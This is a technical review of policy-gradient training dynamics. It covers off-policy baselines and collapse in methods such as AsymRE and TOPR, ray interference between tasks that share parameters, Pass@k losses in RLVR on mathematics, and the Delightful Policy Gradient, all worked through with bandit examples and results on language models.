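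Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues built a method on this update, which they call AsymRE. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they proved that for V below V^μ the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y) \;=\; \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau,\;0\big)}{V^\mu-V}$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising V removes more arms. At V^μ, normally only one survives, the arm with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V). Above V^μ, the outcome depends on the starting policy.

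In this example, three arms pay 1, 0.6 and 0, and the behaviour policy plays them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for a mean reward of 0.46. The table shows the policy that training converges to. The last column gives the number of rounds until the best arm has 99% of the probability, if the policy learned in each round becomes the behaviour policy for the next.

| Baseline V | Final probabilities | Mean reward | Rounds to 99% |
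|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14, 0.66, 0.21 | 0.53 | 29 |
| 0 | 0.22, 0.78, 0 | 0.69 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 0.16, 0.84, 0 | 0.66 | 9 |
| 0.4 to 0.46 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 | never |

A low baseline keeps the best arm but makes learning slow. With a baseline of 0.4 or higher, the best arm disappears in the first round and cannot return. The mean reward still rises from 0.46 to 0.60, so the loss can't be detected from the reward after one round. Arnal and colleagues proved more generally that when the baseline V is below V^μ, the mean reward never falls from one round to the next, but repeated rounds end at the best arm only if V is also below a second threshold, which is 0.4 here.

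A low baseline is therefore dangerous in Chung and colleagues' on-policy bandit but protective in this off-policy one. On-policy, it strengthens whatever the policy has just drawn, and the next draws come from the changed policy. Off-policy, the draws keep coming from μ, so strengthening them pulls the policy towards a fixed distribution. The baseline's own contribution to logit y is V(π(y) − μ(y)), which pulls the policy towards μ when V is negative and pushes it away when V is positive.

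### The threshold in bandits and language models

Arnal and colleagues tested the theorem on a bandit with 100 arms, using exact averages instead of samples. The arms' rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the behaviour policy's mean reward was about 0.54. With a baseline just below that value, the trained policy still used many arms, but with a baseline of 0.54 it used only one. They then ran 40 rounds of 500 steps, replacing the behaviour policy with the trained policy after each round. With baselines at or above the threshold, the policy settled on a suboptimal arm in the first round and never left it. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 also ended with lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less, which is consistent with a second, lower threshold.

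For language models, Arnal and colleagues set the baseline for each prompt to the average reward of eight sampled responses plus a shift δV. This puts the predicted threshold at δV = 0 for every prompt. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and two models of about 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They updated the copy of the model that generated the responses only every 250 steps.

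The threshold appeared at δV = 0, as the theorem predicts. Below zero, raising δV tended to improve training accuracy and, to a lesser degree, test accuracy. At zero and above, both collapsed, and higher shifts made this happen sooner. At zero, they collapsed only near the end of training, but did so in all seven repeated runs. Seven runs at δV = −0.1 were more stable, and Arnal and colleagues suggest a shift of about that size. Entropy also fell faster with higher baselines, as in the bandit.

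Beyond the threshold, however, the networks' results differ from the tabular prediction. In a table, updates with δV = 0 raise the logits of the sampled correct answers, lower those of the sampled wrong answers and leave all others unchanged, because the advantages within a group sum to zero. Accuracy on the training prompts therefore could not fall, although the policy would lose its variety and keep repeating one correct answer per prompt. In the networks, training accuracy crashed. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to lost diversity, since a language model has to answer many different questions. A table has no link between questions, so the crash has to involve something the table leaves out, and shared weights are the obvious candidate.

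*ASymPO* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. Advantages that sum to zero are meant to balance the upward and downward pushes, but the uncorrected loss multiplies each advantage by the response's log-probability under the current policy. As that policy drifts, the log-probabilities of good and bad responses can become very different in size, and the two sides of the loss stop cancelling.

### Keeping the wrong answers

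*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to wrong answers. Lowering the log-probability of a wrong answer improves the uncorrected objective without limit, because the logarithm has no lower bound. This is harmless on-policy, where the model rarely samples a response that has become improbable, but off-policy the response keeps appearing in the old data, and each repetition lowers its probability further.

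They trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs lacked a readable final answer. About a third of the training responses were wrong, so the mean reward was roughly 0.33, well above the effective baseline of zero. For a single bandit with a baseline below the mean reward, Arnal and colleagues' theorem would predict no collapse onto a single response. The result can still fit the theorem, because zero is above the average reward on any question that the model gets right less than half the time. It suggests that a baseline below the overall average does little to prevent collapse when questions vary in difficulty.

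Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, gives correct answers full weight and multiplies each wrong answer's update by π/μ, capped at 1. A wrong answer that the model no longer produces then stops affecting the weights. TOPR kept improving where uncorrected REINFORCE collapsed and PPO stalled. Training on correct answers alone was also stable but reached substantially lower accuracy, so the wrong answers held useful information.

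They then varied the baseline c under TOPR. With a share p of correct answers in the data, the baseline changes their effective share to

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

TOPR's accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10–20%, whether the data held 10% or 50% correct answers, and dropped markedly above 50%. Setting the baseline c to the mean reward, 2p − 1, gives an effective share of exactly 50%. Baselines below the mean, where AsymRE is stable, therefore give effective shares above 50%, where TOPR does poorly. When half the answers are correct, the mean reward is 0 and TOPR's best baseline is between 0.6 and 0.8.

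The two results are compatible because the methods treat wrong answers differently. AsymRE needs a low baseline because nothing else stops it from lowering the probability of wrong answers indefinitely. TOPR already gives wrong answers less weight as they become less likely, so it can emphasise them without this problem. The threshold at the mean therefore applies to the uncorrected loss, not to off-policy training in general.

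A penalty for moving away from the sampling policy also removes the need for a low baseline. Ritter and colleagues' method combines such a penalty with a baseline that is never below the group's mean reward, and it trained stably with the sampling policy up to 400 updates behind. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) explains why this can work. With the penalty, reward minus penalty is the same for every response under the optimal policy, so subtracting the group mean leaves zero and the policy stops changing. Without either the penalty or full importance weights, the update generally changes even the optimal policy.

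Cao and colleagues also show that lowering the baseline by δ is the same as adding δ times an imitation term, which trains the model to reproduce the behaviour policy's responses, both good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits AsymRE's loss in the same way. AsymRE therefore looks more like an easy way to apply an old precaution, staying close to the data, than a new principle.

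### How much the remedy helps

Arnal and colleagues found that AsymRE with δV = −0.1 learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final accuracy when the data were up to 250 updates old, though they called for further tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, along with MinPRO, which the paper introduces. MinPRO scales down the update to a token if an earlier token is much less likely under the current model than under the old one. The scores are percentages averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

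| Age of the data, in updates | GRPO | AsymRE | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–47 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 59.4 |
| 64–79 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 58.3 |

GRPO scored 57.8 with nearly fresh data, so stale data lowered its score by about 11 points. The lower baseline recovered at most two of those points.

The comparison is not quite fair to AsymRE. Lei and colleagues adapted it by lowering the baseline halfway from the group's mean reward to its minimum and dividing by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and −1, the halfway shift equals the share of correct answers. On a question the model gets right half the time, the shift is therefore 0.5, five times what Arnal and colleagues suggest. Lei and colleagues also used a learning rate about 17 times higher than Arnal and colleagues did for Llama 8B, so the policy may have moved further from its data in fewer updates. And because they report each method's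 best checkpoint, their scores would not show a later collapse, which is the failure the bandit theorem is about.

Even so, tuning alone is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap to MinPRO. The bandit correctly predicted the direction of the baseline's effect and, in Arnal and colleagues' setup, the value at which training breaks down. It was less useful for finding the best remedy, because a language model's correction for stale data has to work across thousands of tokens, and the bandit involves only one decision.

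## Learning plateaus when tasks share parameters

Shared weights are the obvious suspect in the collapse of Arnal and colleagues' language models, and a bandit with a single shared parameter is enough to show one way in which sharing does harm. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, used one to explain why reinforcement learning can make almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly improve. (The name comes from a plot of the learning paths that looks a little like a ray, the fish.)

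### Two contexts and one shared bias

In context 1 the right arm is arm 1, and in context 2 it is arm 2. The right arm pays 1 and the wrong arm pays 0. Each context has a parameter of its own, θ₁ or θ₂. A third parameter, θ₃, is a general preference for arm 1 over arm 2, and it applies in both contexts. It stands in for the shared weights of a network. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), the success rates in the two contexts are

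$$J_1=\sigma(\theta_1+\theta_3), \qquad J_2=\sigma(\theta_2-\theta_3)$$

Raising θ₃ helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2, as the gradients show:

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,\,0,\,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The inner product of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) is −1, and each vector has length √2, so the cosine is −1/2 whatever the success rates are.

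Training follows the sum of the two gradients. Write g₁ for J₁(1−J₁) and g₂ for J₂(1−J₂). With exact gradients and very small steps, the success rates then change at

$$\dot J_1 = g_1\,(2g_1 - g_2)$$
$$\dot J_2 = g_2\,(2g_2 - g_1)$$

In each bracket, the first term is the progress from the context's own gradient, and the second is the damage from the other context. Suppose the success rates are 0.1 in context 1 and 0.5 in context 2. Then g₁ is 0.09 and g₂ is 0.25. The first success rate changes at a rate of 0.09 × (0.18 − 0.25) = −0.0063, and the second at 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.09) = +0.1025. The policy gets worse in context 1 even though the gradient is exact and the total reward rises.

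The first success rate, J₁, falls whenever g₂ is more than twice g₁. When both success rates are low, this happens roughly when J₁ is less than half of J₂. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. Context 1 wins in a second, mirror-image region. If the policy starts close to zero success in both contexts, with every direction from zero equally likely, it starts in one of the two regions about 59% of the time.

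When J₁ starts at 0.1 and J₂ at 0.5, J₁ dips only to about 0.084 and then recovers. When J₁ starts at 0.01 instead, solving the equations numerically shows that it falls much further, to about 0.0007. By then J₂ is above 0.99, so context 2 has nearly stopped interfering, but context 1's own gradient is almost zero. J₁ grows at no more than about 2J₁² per unit of time, so recovery takes over 600 units. Without the other context, learning from 0.01 would have taken about 50 units.

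The policy is then close to a saddle point, where one success rate is 0 and the other is 1. The gradient at the saddle point is zero, and learning paths approach it from one direction and leave in another. Schaul and colleagues define a plateau as a point where learning stops slowing down and starts speeding up, and its flatness as the speed of learning there. In this bandit, plateaus lie where J₁ + J₂ = 1, and the speed is 2J₁²(1−J₁)². A speed of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to success rates of about 0.002 and 0.998. When both success rates are 0.5, the speed is 0.125, more than 12,000 times as high.

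### Removing the sharing or the feedback

These plateaus require both interference and a policy that generates its own training data. When the policy rarely picks the right arm in a context, it rarely gets a reward to learn from there, which accounts for the factor J in J(1−J). Supervised learning provides the right arm every time, so the factor becomes 1−J. When two contexts have success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, supervised training increases the first at a rate of 0.117 and the second at 0.025. The cosine between their gradients is still −1/2, but the weaker context now has the larger gradient, so interference mainly slows the context that is already doing well.

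Schaul and colleagues tested the effects of the shared bias and on-policy data in simulations whose starting success rates added up to 0.2. With both, 20% of runs crossed a very flat plateau, with a speed of 10⁻⁵ or less. Such plateaus largely vanished when each context had its own table or network, when the learner picked arms uniformly at random, or when it trained on labels. Unequal starting success rates made a flat plateau more likely. With exact gradients, about half of the starting points with the same total led to plateaus that made learning roughly ten times slower than necessary.

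The saddle points remain even when each context has its own table. A context that starts at 0.01 still learns slowly, for the same reason that a policy is slow to leave a wrong arm under exact gradients. But with separate tables, training on other contexts cannot first lower it to 0.0007.

Random exploration removes the plateaus because it gives a context useful data even when the policy does badly there. Mixing in 10% random actions is enough to keep the learning signal above zero even when the policy's success rate is zero. This remedy is useless for a language model because random tokens almost never form a correct proof.

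### More contexts and deeper networks

With eight contexts and eight arms, runs typically learned about three contexts before the first plateau. After that, most runs learned one context at a time, with exponentially longer plateaus in between. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. Performance on the last contexts has been declining for longest, so learning on them starts from the lowest success rates. Learning a late context may also be limited to weight changes that preserve performance on all the earlier ones, because training on those contexts quickly reverses any other change. Adding arms that are wrong in every context, without adding contexts, made the problem easier, since avoiding those arms is always correct.

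*Ray Interference* provides little evidence about deep networks. Schaul and colleagues replaced the simple policy with wider and deeper networks, but only on the same bandit. The dynamics stayed qualitatively the same, so extra layers do not automatically prevent interference. The researchers argued, but did not test, that interference also causes plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent has to learn both to avoid ghosts and to eat them. They also pointed out that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus, perhaps because learning one task can help with another.

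One proposed test of whether ray interference causes plateaus is to give each task its own network, or to train on data that don't depend on the current policy. If ray interference is the cause, either change should shrink the plateaus. Researchers also have to look at individual runs, because averaging runs that plateau at different times produces a smooth curve.

### From contexts to maths problems

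In RLVR, the contexts are thousands of problems that share nearly all of a model's weights. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) shows that RLOO gives a problem with success rate J an effective weight of J(1−J), as in the bandit, while GRPO gives it a weight of √(J(1−J)). With GRPO's weights and exact averages, the first success rate in the worked example rises at 0.009 instead of falling at 0.0063. The winner-take-all region shrinks but does not disappear. If J₂ is 0.5, J₁ falls when it is below about 0.07 with GRPO's weights, compared with 0.15 with RLOO's. Small groups reduce this benefit. At a success rate of 0.01, a group of eight responses contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

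(Giving hard problems still more weight, which Osband's reweighted policy gradient also does in its own way, raised accuracy from about 0.74 to 0.80 when Heckel and colleagues trained a base model on arithmetic puzzles, but made no notable difference for models that already reasoned well.)

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for interference in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems and tested them on four benchmarks. Their main measure was Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while Pass@k at the largest k fell in 10 of them. The table gives the percentages for Minerva, a set of science and maths questions.

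| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | SELF | Pass@256: base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's single most likely answer is wrong and adds a term that keeps the original model's responses probable. At the largest k, SELF beat the original model in 9 of the 12 combinations. Because it makes both changes at once, these results do not show how much of the improvement comes from leaving out the easy problems.

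To measure interference more directly, Nguyen and colleagues sampled four responses per training problem from the original model and tracked how each update changed their log-probabilities. As training continued, updates affected problems outside the batch more and more, and increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to them. On test problems, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions correlated with larger drops in Pass@128. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both measures fall whenever correct solutions become rarer, whatever the cause.

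Nguyen and colleagues' best example of sharing is the style of reasoning. The Qwen models initially solved some problems in Python and others in plain language. Plain language was more accurate on the training problems, and after training the models used it almost exclusively. On Minerva, code had been more accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost coverage there to the switch. But here a style learned in training carried over to problems where it works less well, which is different from two training problems competing for the same parameter.

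Nguyen and colleagues' own bandit has one random input, 50 actions and a linear softmax policy. When two actions were correct and the policy started out peaked, REINFORCE favoured the one that was already more likely, whereas maximum likelihood, which trains on both equally, ended with equal probabilities. This bandit can show how a policy loses variety on a single problem, but because it has only one context, it too cannot show how progress on one problem harms another.

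### Easy problems that slow down hard ones

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the two-context bandit, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on just two problems, one easy and one hard. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model learned the easy one quickly but then took far longer to solve the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. A related problem that was similarly easy did less harm. (The paper's text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes a slowdown.) A change to the bandit's shared bias that helps one context always hurts the other, whereas a change to a network's weights that helps one problem can either help or hurt the other.

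Qu and colleagues found the same pattern with 256 hard problems, none of which the original model had solved in 128 attempts. Training on these alone brought Pass@1 on them to 13.6%. Adding 256 easy problems reduced it to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%. Dilution is unlikely to explain most of this drop, though it could explain some, since hard problems make up a smaller share of a larger mixture. When they also included versions of the hard problems that came with the opening of a human-written solution, Pass@1 was 15.5% without easy problems and still 14.0% with 1,000 of them. In bandit terms, these hints raise the low starting success rate that makes a context vulnerable.

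Mixing easy problems with hard ones does not always do this much harm. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such mixtures and found that replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones only slightly lowered performance on hard problems. Training on hard problems alone made the model lose much of its ability to solve easy ones. *POPE* and *IsoCompute Playbook* differ in model, data and training length, so it is hard to say why *POPE* found so much more harm.

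Cheng and colleagues also report a case where a bandit prediction failed. They argue that in a tabular bandit, a fixed budget of samples is better used for many updates with few samples each. In language models, the best number of responses per problem instead grew with the budget, up to a limit. They attribute the difference to interference, where training on some problems lowers performance on others. Even some problems that the original model solved 30–60% of the time ended training with a success rate near zero, and this was less common with 128 responses per problem than with 8 at the same total budget. In a table, comparing responses within a group should never lower a problem's success rate, so these failures suggest that training on other problems was responsible.

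*ReSI-Math* (2026) found interference even when models trained on one problem at a time. Relearning one problem sometimes suppressed others that the model had already mastered.

### Disputes about the cause

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the fall in Pass@k to success rates moving towards 1 on some problems and down on others, much as happens in the bandit. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Over the last 15 passes, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts, Pass@256 rose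 above the original model's. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

This account still requires shared weights, because the benchmark problems are not in the training set, but the harm occurs at a different stage than in the bandit. In the bandit, a solved context has no gradient, so it stops interfering. Chen and colleagues give every correct answer a reward of 1 and subtract no baseline, so a problem still changes the weights when all eight answers are correct.

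Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions how common the fall in Pass@k is. Among nine public models, only one showed a statistically supported switch from an early gain to a later loss as k increased, and only narrowly. Limits on response length distort such comparisons because original models tend to write longer answers and reach the limit more often. With a generous limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed a clear switch, while two with 7 billion showed no supported loss. Nguyen and colleagues allowed the Qwen models only 3,072 tokens, so their comparisons may be distorted in the same way.

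Where the loss was real, Yang found that training improved hard problems on average, which contradicts a simple rule that the hardest problems get worse. All of the loss came from the 2–3% of previously solvable problems on which the model came to repeat one wrong answer. This kind of collapse also occurs in majority-vote training. The initial success rate predicts the outcome poorly. For example, the original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

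In the two-context bandit, the success rates determine the subsequent course of learning, because the cosine is always −1/2. Qu and colleagues' results with related and unrelated easy problems suggest that in a language model the cosine varies between pairs of problems. Predicting which problems will lose would then require a measure of interference for each pair. For 40,000 training problems that is about 800 million pairs, and Nguyen and colleagues thought computing the gradient products directly would take too much computation.

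## Delightful Policy Gradient, tested from bandits to transformers

In the two-context bandit, the weaker context falls behind because its gradient is smallest when its success rate is lowest. Osband treats this as a flaw in the policy gradient itself, and corrects it by multiplying each sampled update by a factor that depends on how improbable the action was. The method, Delightful Policy Gradient (DG), started from an analysis of bandits, and Osband then tested it on an image classifier, small transformers and simulated robots.

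### The gate

The surprisal of an action is ℓ = −log π(a), which is large when the policy rarely chooses that action. Osband defines delight as the advantage U times the surprisal, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a gate between 0 and 1:

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{U\ell}{T}\right)=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a)^{U/T}}$$

T is a temperature, which Osband sets to 1 in the experiments. DG multiplies the usual REINFORCE update by w.

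An action with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of log 100, about 4.6. With a baseline of 0.5, a success (reward 1) has a delight of 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 and a gate of 0.91, while a failure (reward 0) has a delight of −2.3 and a gate of 0.09. REINFORCE with a learning rate of 1 would change the action's logit by +0.495 after a success or −0.495 after a failure. DG changes it by +0.45 or −0.045, so a success moves the logit ten times as far as a failure. For an action with probability 0.9, the gates are 0.51 and 0.49, and DG behaves like ordinary policy gradient at half the learning rate.

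The rationale for this asymmetry is that the policy already avoids the rare failure, so lowering its probability further gains little. Raising the probability of a rare success earns reward and produces more data about that action.

The gate also means that DG's average update is no longer the gradient of expected reward, and that its direction can depend on the baseline. The scale of the rewards matters too, because doubling them makes the gate act more like an on-off switch. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) therefore recommends keeping advantages at around one in size.

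### Less sideways noise within one context

Suppose one of K arms pays 1 and the others pay 0. The policy picks the right arm with probability 1−ε, and the wrong arms share ε equally. The exact gradient raises the right arm's logit and lowers the others equally. Drawing the right arm produces an update in exactly that direction. Drawing a wrong arm lowers that arm's logit most, so much of the update is perpendicular to the gradient. These perpendicular parts cancel over infinitely many draws, but not in a batch of 100.

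In this symmetric bandit, every wrong arm gets the same gate, w₋, and the right arm gets a larger one, w₊. Osband proved that DG keeps the average direction and multiplies the sideways variance by w₋². The alignment gap is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the batch's update and the exact gradient. For reasonably large batches, the share of this gap that DG leaves is about

$$\left(\frac{w_-}{(1-b)\,w_+ + b\,w_-}\right)^2$$

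where b is the baseline. With 100 arms, an error rate of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.5, each wrong arm has a probability of about 0.005. The gates are then 0.066 for a wrong arm and 0.586 for the right one, the denominator is 0.326, and the result is 0.04. Only 4% of the alignment gap remains. Since the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, ordinary policy gradient would need a batch about 24 times as large to do as well. At an error rate of 0.1, only 1% remains.

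Osband also simulated this bandit with steps of fixed length, so that only the direction of the update could affect learning. DG learned faster than ordinary policy gradient, whose updates became less well aligned again late in training, when wrong draws were rare but each still caused a large sideways step.

If the wrong arms have unequal probabilities, their gates differ and DG's average direction has a small error. This error disappears as the policy concentrates on the correct arm.

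### Two ideal directions across contexts

A network has to improve in many contexts with each update. Let pₙ be the success rate in context n, and let vₙ be the gradient of log pₙ. The exact gradient of the total success rate is the sum of pₙvₙ, which weights each context by its current success rate. Supervised training with labels usually minimises cross-entropy, which means maximising the sum of log pₙ. The gradient of that sum is the sum of the vₙ, which weights every context equally.

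When contexts share no parameters and steps have a fixed length, weighting by success rate gives the largest immediate gain in total success. But this weighting is self-reinforcing, because a context that improves gets more weight in the next update. Equal weighting gives the largest immediate gain in the sum of log success rates, so it favours contexts where the policy still does badly.

In Osband's example, policy gradient gives more weight to the vector vₙ of an image the classifier gets right 99% of the time than to that of an image it gets right 50% of the time. But vₙ itself shrinks in proportion to 1−pₙ, so an image's whole contribution is proportional to pₙ(1−pₙ), and the image at 50% contributes about 25 times as much as the one at 99%. Policy gradient instead neglects images with low success rates.

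With a baseline of zero, only right answers produce an update, and DG's average direction is

$$\sum_n \frac{p_n}{1+p_n}\,v_n$$

When two contexts have success rates of 0.9 and 0.01, policy gradient gives the first 90 times as much weight as the second, and DG gives it 48 times as much. Osband proved that DG's average direction is closer to equal weighting than policy gradient's if the contexts are independent, their success rates are not all equal, and the temperature is above 1/2. More samples cannot remove this difference, because it is in the average update. DG again learned faster in a simulation with exact gradients and 100 contexts of ten arms each.

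A zero baseline is a mild case, since 1+pₙ can change the ratio by at most a factor of two. If each context's baseline is instead its own success rate, with ten arms and equally likely wrong answers, the single-context formula gives a ratio of about 6 to 1.

### MNIST and the choice of target

In the MNIST contextual bandit, with batches of 100 images, DG closed about half of the gap in classification error between ordinary policy gradient and supervised training, although only the supervised network was given the labels.

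Osband also used MNIST to test each effect separately, comparing updates based on one sampled answer per image with updates based on 100. With 100 answers, DG lost most of its advantage in matching the exact policy gradient, as expected if that advantage comes from reduced noise, but kept its advantage in matching the equal-weight direction. Extra samples brought ordinary policy gradient closer to the error it reaches with exact gradients. DG's error fell below that level with all four baselines tested, which reduced noise alone can't explain.

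DG also stayed ahead when Osband varied the batch size from 1 to 1,000 and the network width from 1 to 2,048. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary policy gradient did not bring its error down to DG's, and a gate based on a weighted sum of advantage and surprisal did worse than one based on their product.

The weakness of the exact policy gradient is more obvious on much harder tasks. In *Planning to Learn*, Osband (2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset. He computed the policy gradient exactly from the labels, so sampling noise and poor exploration played no part in the result. The network reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, compared with 62% for cross-entropy at the same learning rate.

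But *Planning to Learn* also shows that equal weighting is not always the best target. Suppose a classifier has log-odds of 2 on one image and −4 on another (success rates of 0.88 and 0.018), and training has time to add 4 units of log-odds in total. Adding all 4 to the harder image raises the summed success rate by 0.48. Exact policy gradient adds 2 to each image, which raises the sum by only 0.20. Cross-entropy fails when many images are too hard to fix in the time left, because it gives those images the most weight. On MNIST with clean labels, exact policy gradient had a higher error than cross-entropy, but it had a lower error once at least 20% of the training labels were random. A loss that moved from cross-entropy towards policy gradient as the end of training approached did better than both, and reached 67.5% on ImageNet.

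By the same analysis, DG's average update with a zero baseline values each image as if about 0.7 units of log-odds remained to be gained, regardless of how much training is left. On ImageNet, Osband found that fixing this amount at 3 or less did substantially worse than cross-entropy. DG may therefore need a baseline that shifts more weight to hard examples to work on a task that difficult.

### Transformers and simulated robots

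The token-reversal experiments used a two-layer transformer and batches of 100 sequences. DG gates each token separately by its surprisal. Osband compared it with REINFORCE, PPO and PMPO, a method that uses the sign of the advantage but ignores surprisal. After tuning, PPO had a regret (accumulated shortfall in reward) of about 0.03 and PMPO about 0.08, while DG stayed below 0.01. DG also had the lowest regret in all eight variants of the task, which included copying the sequence and inverting its symbols.

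Delightful Policy Gradient's lead grew as the sequences became longer and the alphabet larger. This fits the bandit explanation, since correct outputs become exponentially rarer and each one more valuable to learn from. But it is weaker evidence than the MNIST results, because the main comparisons are of error rather than the direction of the updates.

Osband tested DG on 28 simulated control tasks in which virtual bodies have to balance, hop or run. Each training run lasted 10 million steps. DG matched or beat the best competing method on most tasks and was never the worst. PPO collapsed on a task where a humanoid has to run, and ordinary policy gradient failed on a hopping task.

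Actions in the control tasks are continuous, so the policy gives them a probability density instead of a probability. A density can be greater than 1, which makes the surprisal negative and reverses the gate, so a success gets less than half weight. Surprisal also depends on the units used to measure the action. Osband limited log-densities to between −10 and 10 and found this sufficient. The bandit theorems don't cover any of this. The control results are good evidence that the method is robust, but they don't show that it works there for the reasons found in the bandit.

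### Escape from a wrong corner

Bandit theory also predicts that DG should help a policy recover from a strong preference for the wrong arm. As the temperature approaches zero, the gate becomes an on/off switch that excludes every below-average action. These include arms worse than the preferred one, which strengthen the policy's preference by lowering the mean reward.

In the earlier self-trapping example (rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, probabilities of 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05), the exact gradient raised the favourite's logit at a rate of 0.037 and the best arm's at 0.0014. With the switch, the rates are 0.0009 for the favourite and 0.0010 for the best arm, so the best arm starts to catch up at once. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.0036 and 0.0008, so the favourite still pulls ahead from this starting point, but about a twelfth as fast as with the exact gradient.

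For the zero-temperature version, Mei and Osband proved an upper bound on the time until the best arm draws level with the favourite or the policy leaves the neighbourhood of the corner:

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{\pi(j)}{\pi(a^*)}$$

Here j is the favourite, a\* is the best arm, Δ is the difference between their rewards, and ε is the combined initial probability of all arms except the favourite. The policy has to start close to the corner, with a probability of at least ε/K on the best arm.

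They call this bound logarithmic, in contrast to the potentially exponential delay of ordinary policy gradient. It is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, but its factor of 1/ε also grows as the policy moves deeper into the corner. The condition on the best arm ties the ratio to ε, so the whole bound grows roughly like log(1/ε)/ε. With only two arms, there is no worse arm to ignore, and near the corner the zero-temperature rule closes the gap between the logits at almost the same speed as the exact gradient. DG stops a favourite from strengthening itself, but it still learns slowly about an arm with very low probability.

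Preventing the trap can make a large difference when there are worse arms. In Mei and Osband's simulations with three arms, DG's escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, while ordinary policy gradient's grew faster. Mei and Osband also proved that DG eventually finds the optimal policy in any bandit with distinct rewards, and that it does so in tabular problems with many states under further conditions.

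### When states share a parameter

Mei and Osband's counterexample shows that this guarantee can fail when states share parameters. A program starts in one of two states with equal probability and chooses between two actions. The first action gives a reward of +10 in state 1 and −100 in state 2, and the second always gives 0. A single parameter sets the same probability p of choosing the first action in both states. The expected reward is −45p, so the best choice is p = 0.

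The exact gradient with respect to the parameter is −45p(1−p). It is always negative, so ordinary policy gradient drives p to zero. The zero-temperature version of DG keeps only above-average actions, which are the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. Their advantages are 10(1−p) and 100p. Multiplying each by the action's probability and by its effect on the parameter, then averaging over the states, gives

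$$\tfrac12\big[\,10\,p(1-p)^2-100\,p^2(1-p)\,\big]=5\,p(1-p)(1-11p)$$

This is positive when p is below 1/11 and negative when it is above, so p settles at 1/11. The expected reward there is about −4.1 instead of 0. At a temperature of 1, p settles near 0.116, which is slightly worse. Even a policy that starts close to p = 0 moves away from it.

The gate causes this. When the first action is rare, taking it in state 2 combines high surprisal with a negative advantage, so DG discards the −100 sample that should correct the policy. The problem also occurs with smaller rewards. With payoffs of +0.1 and −1, which suit Osband's advice about scale, solving the equations numerically still gives a final p of about 0.04.

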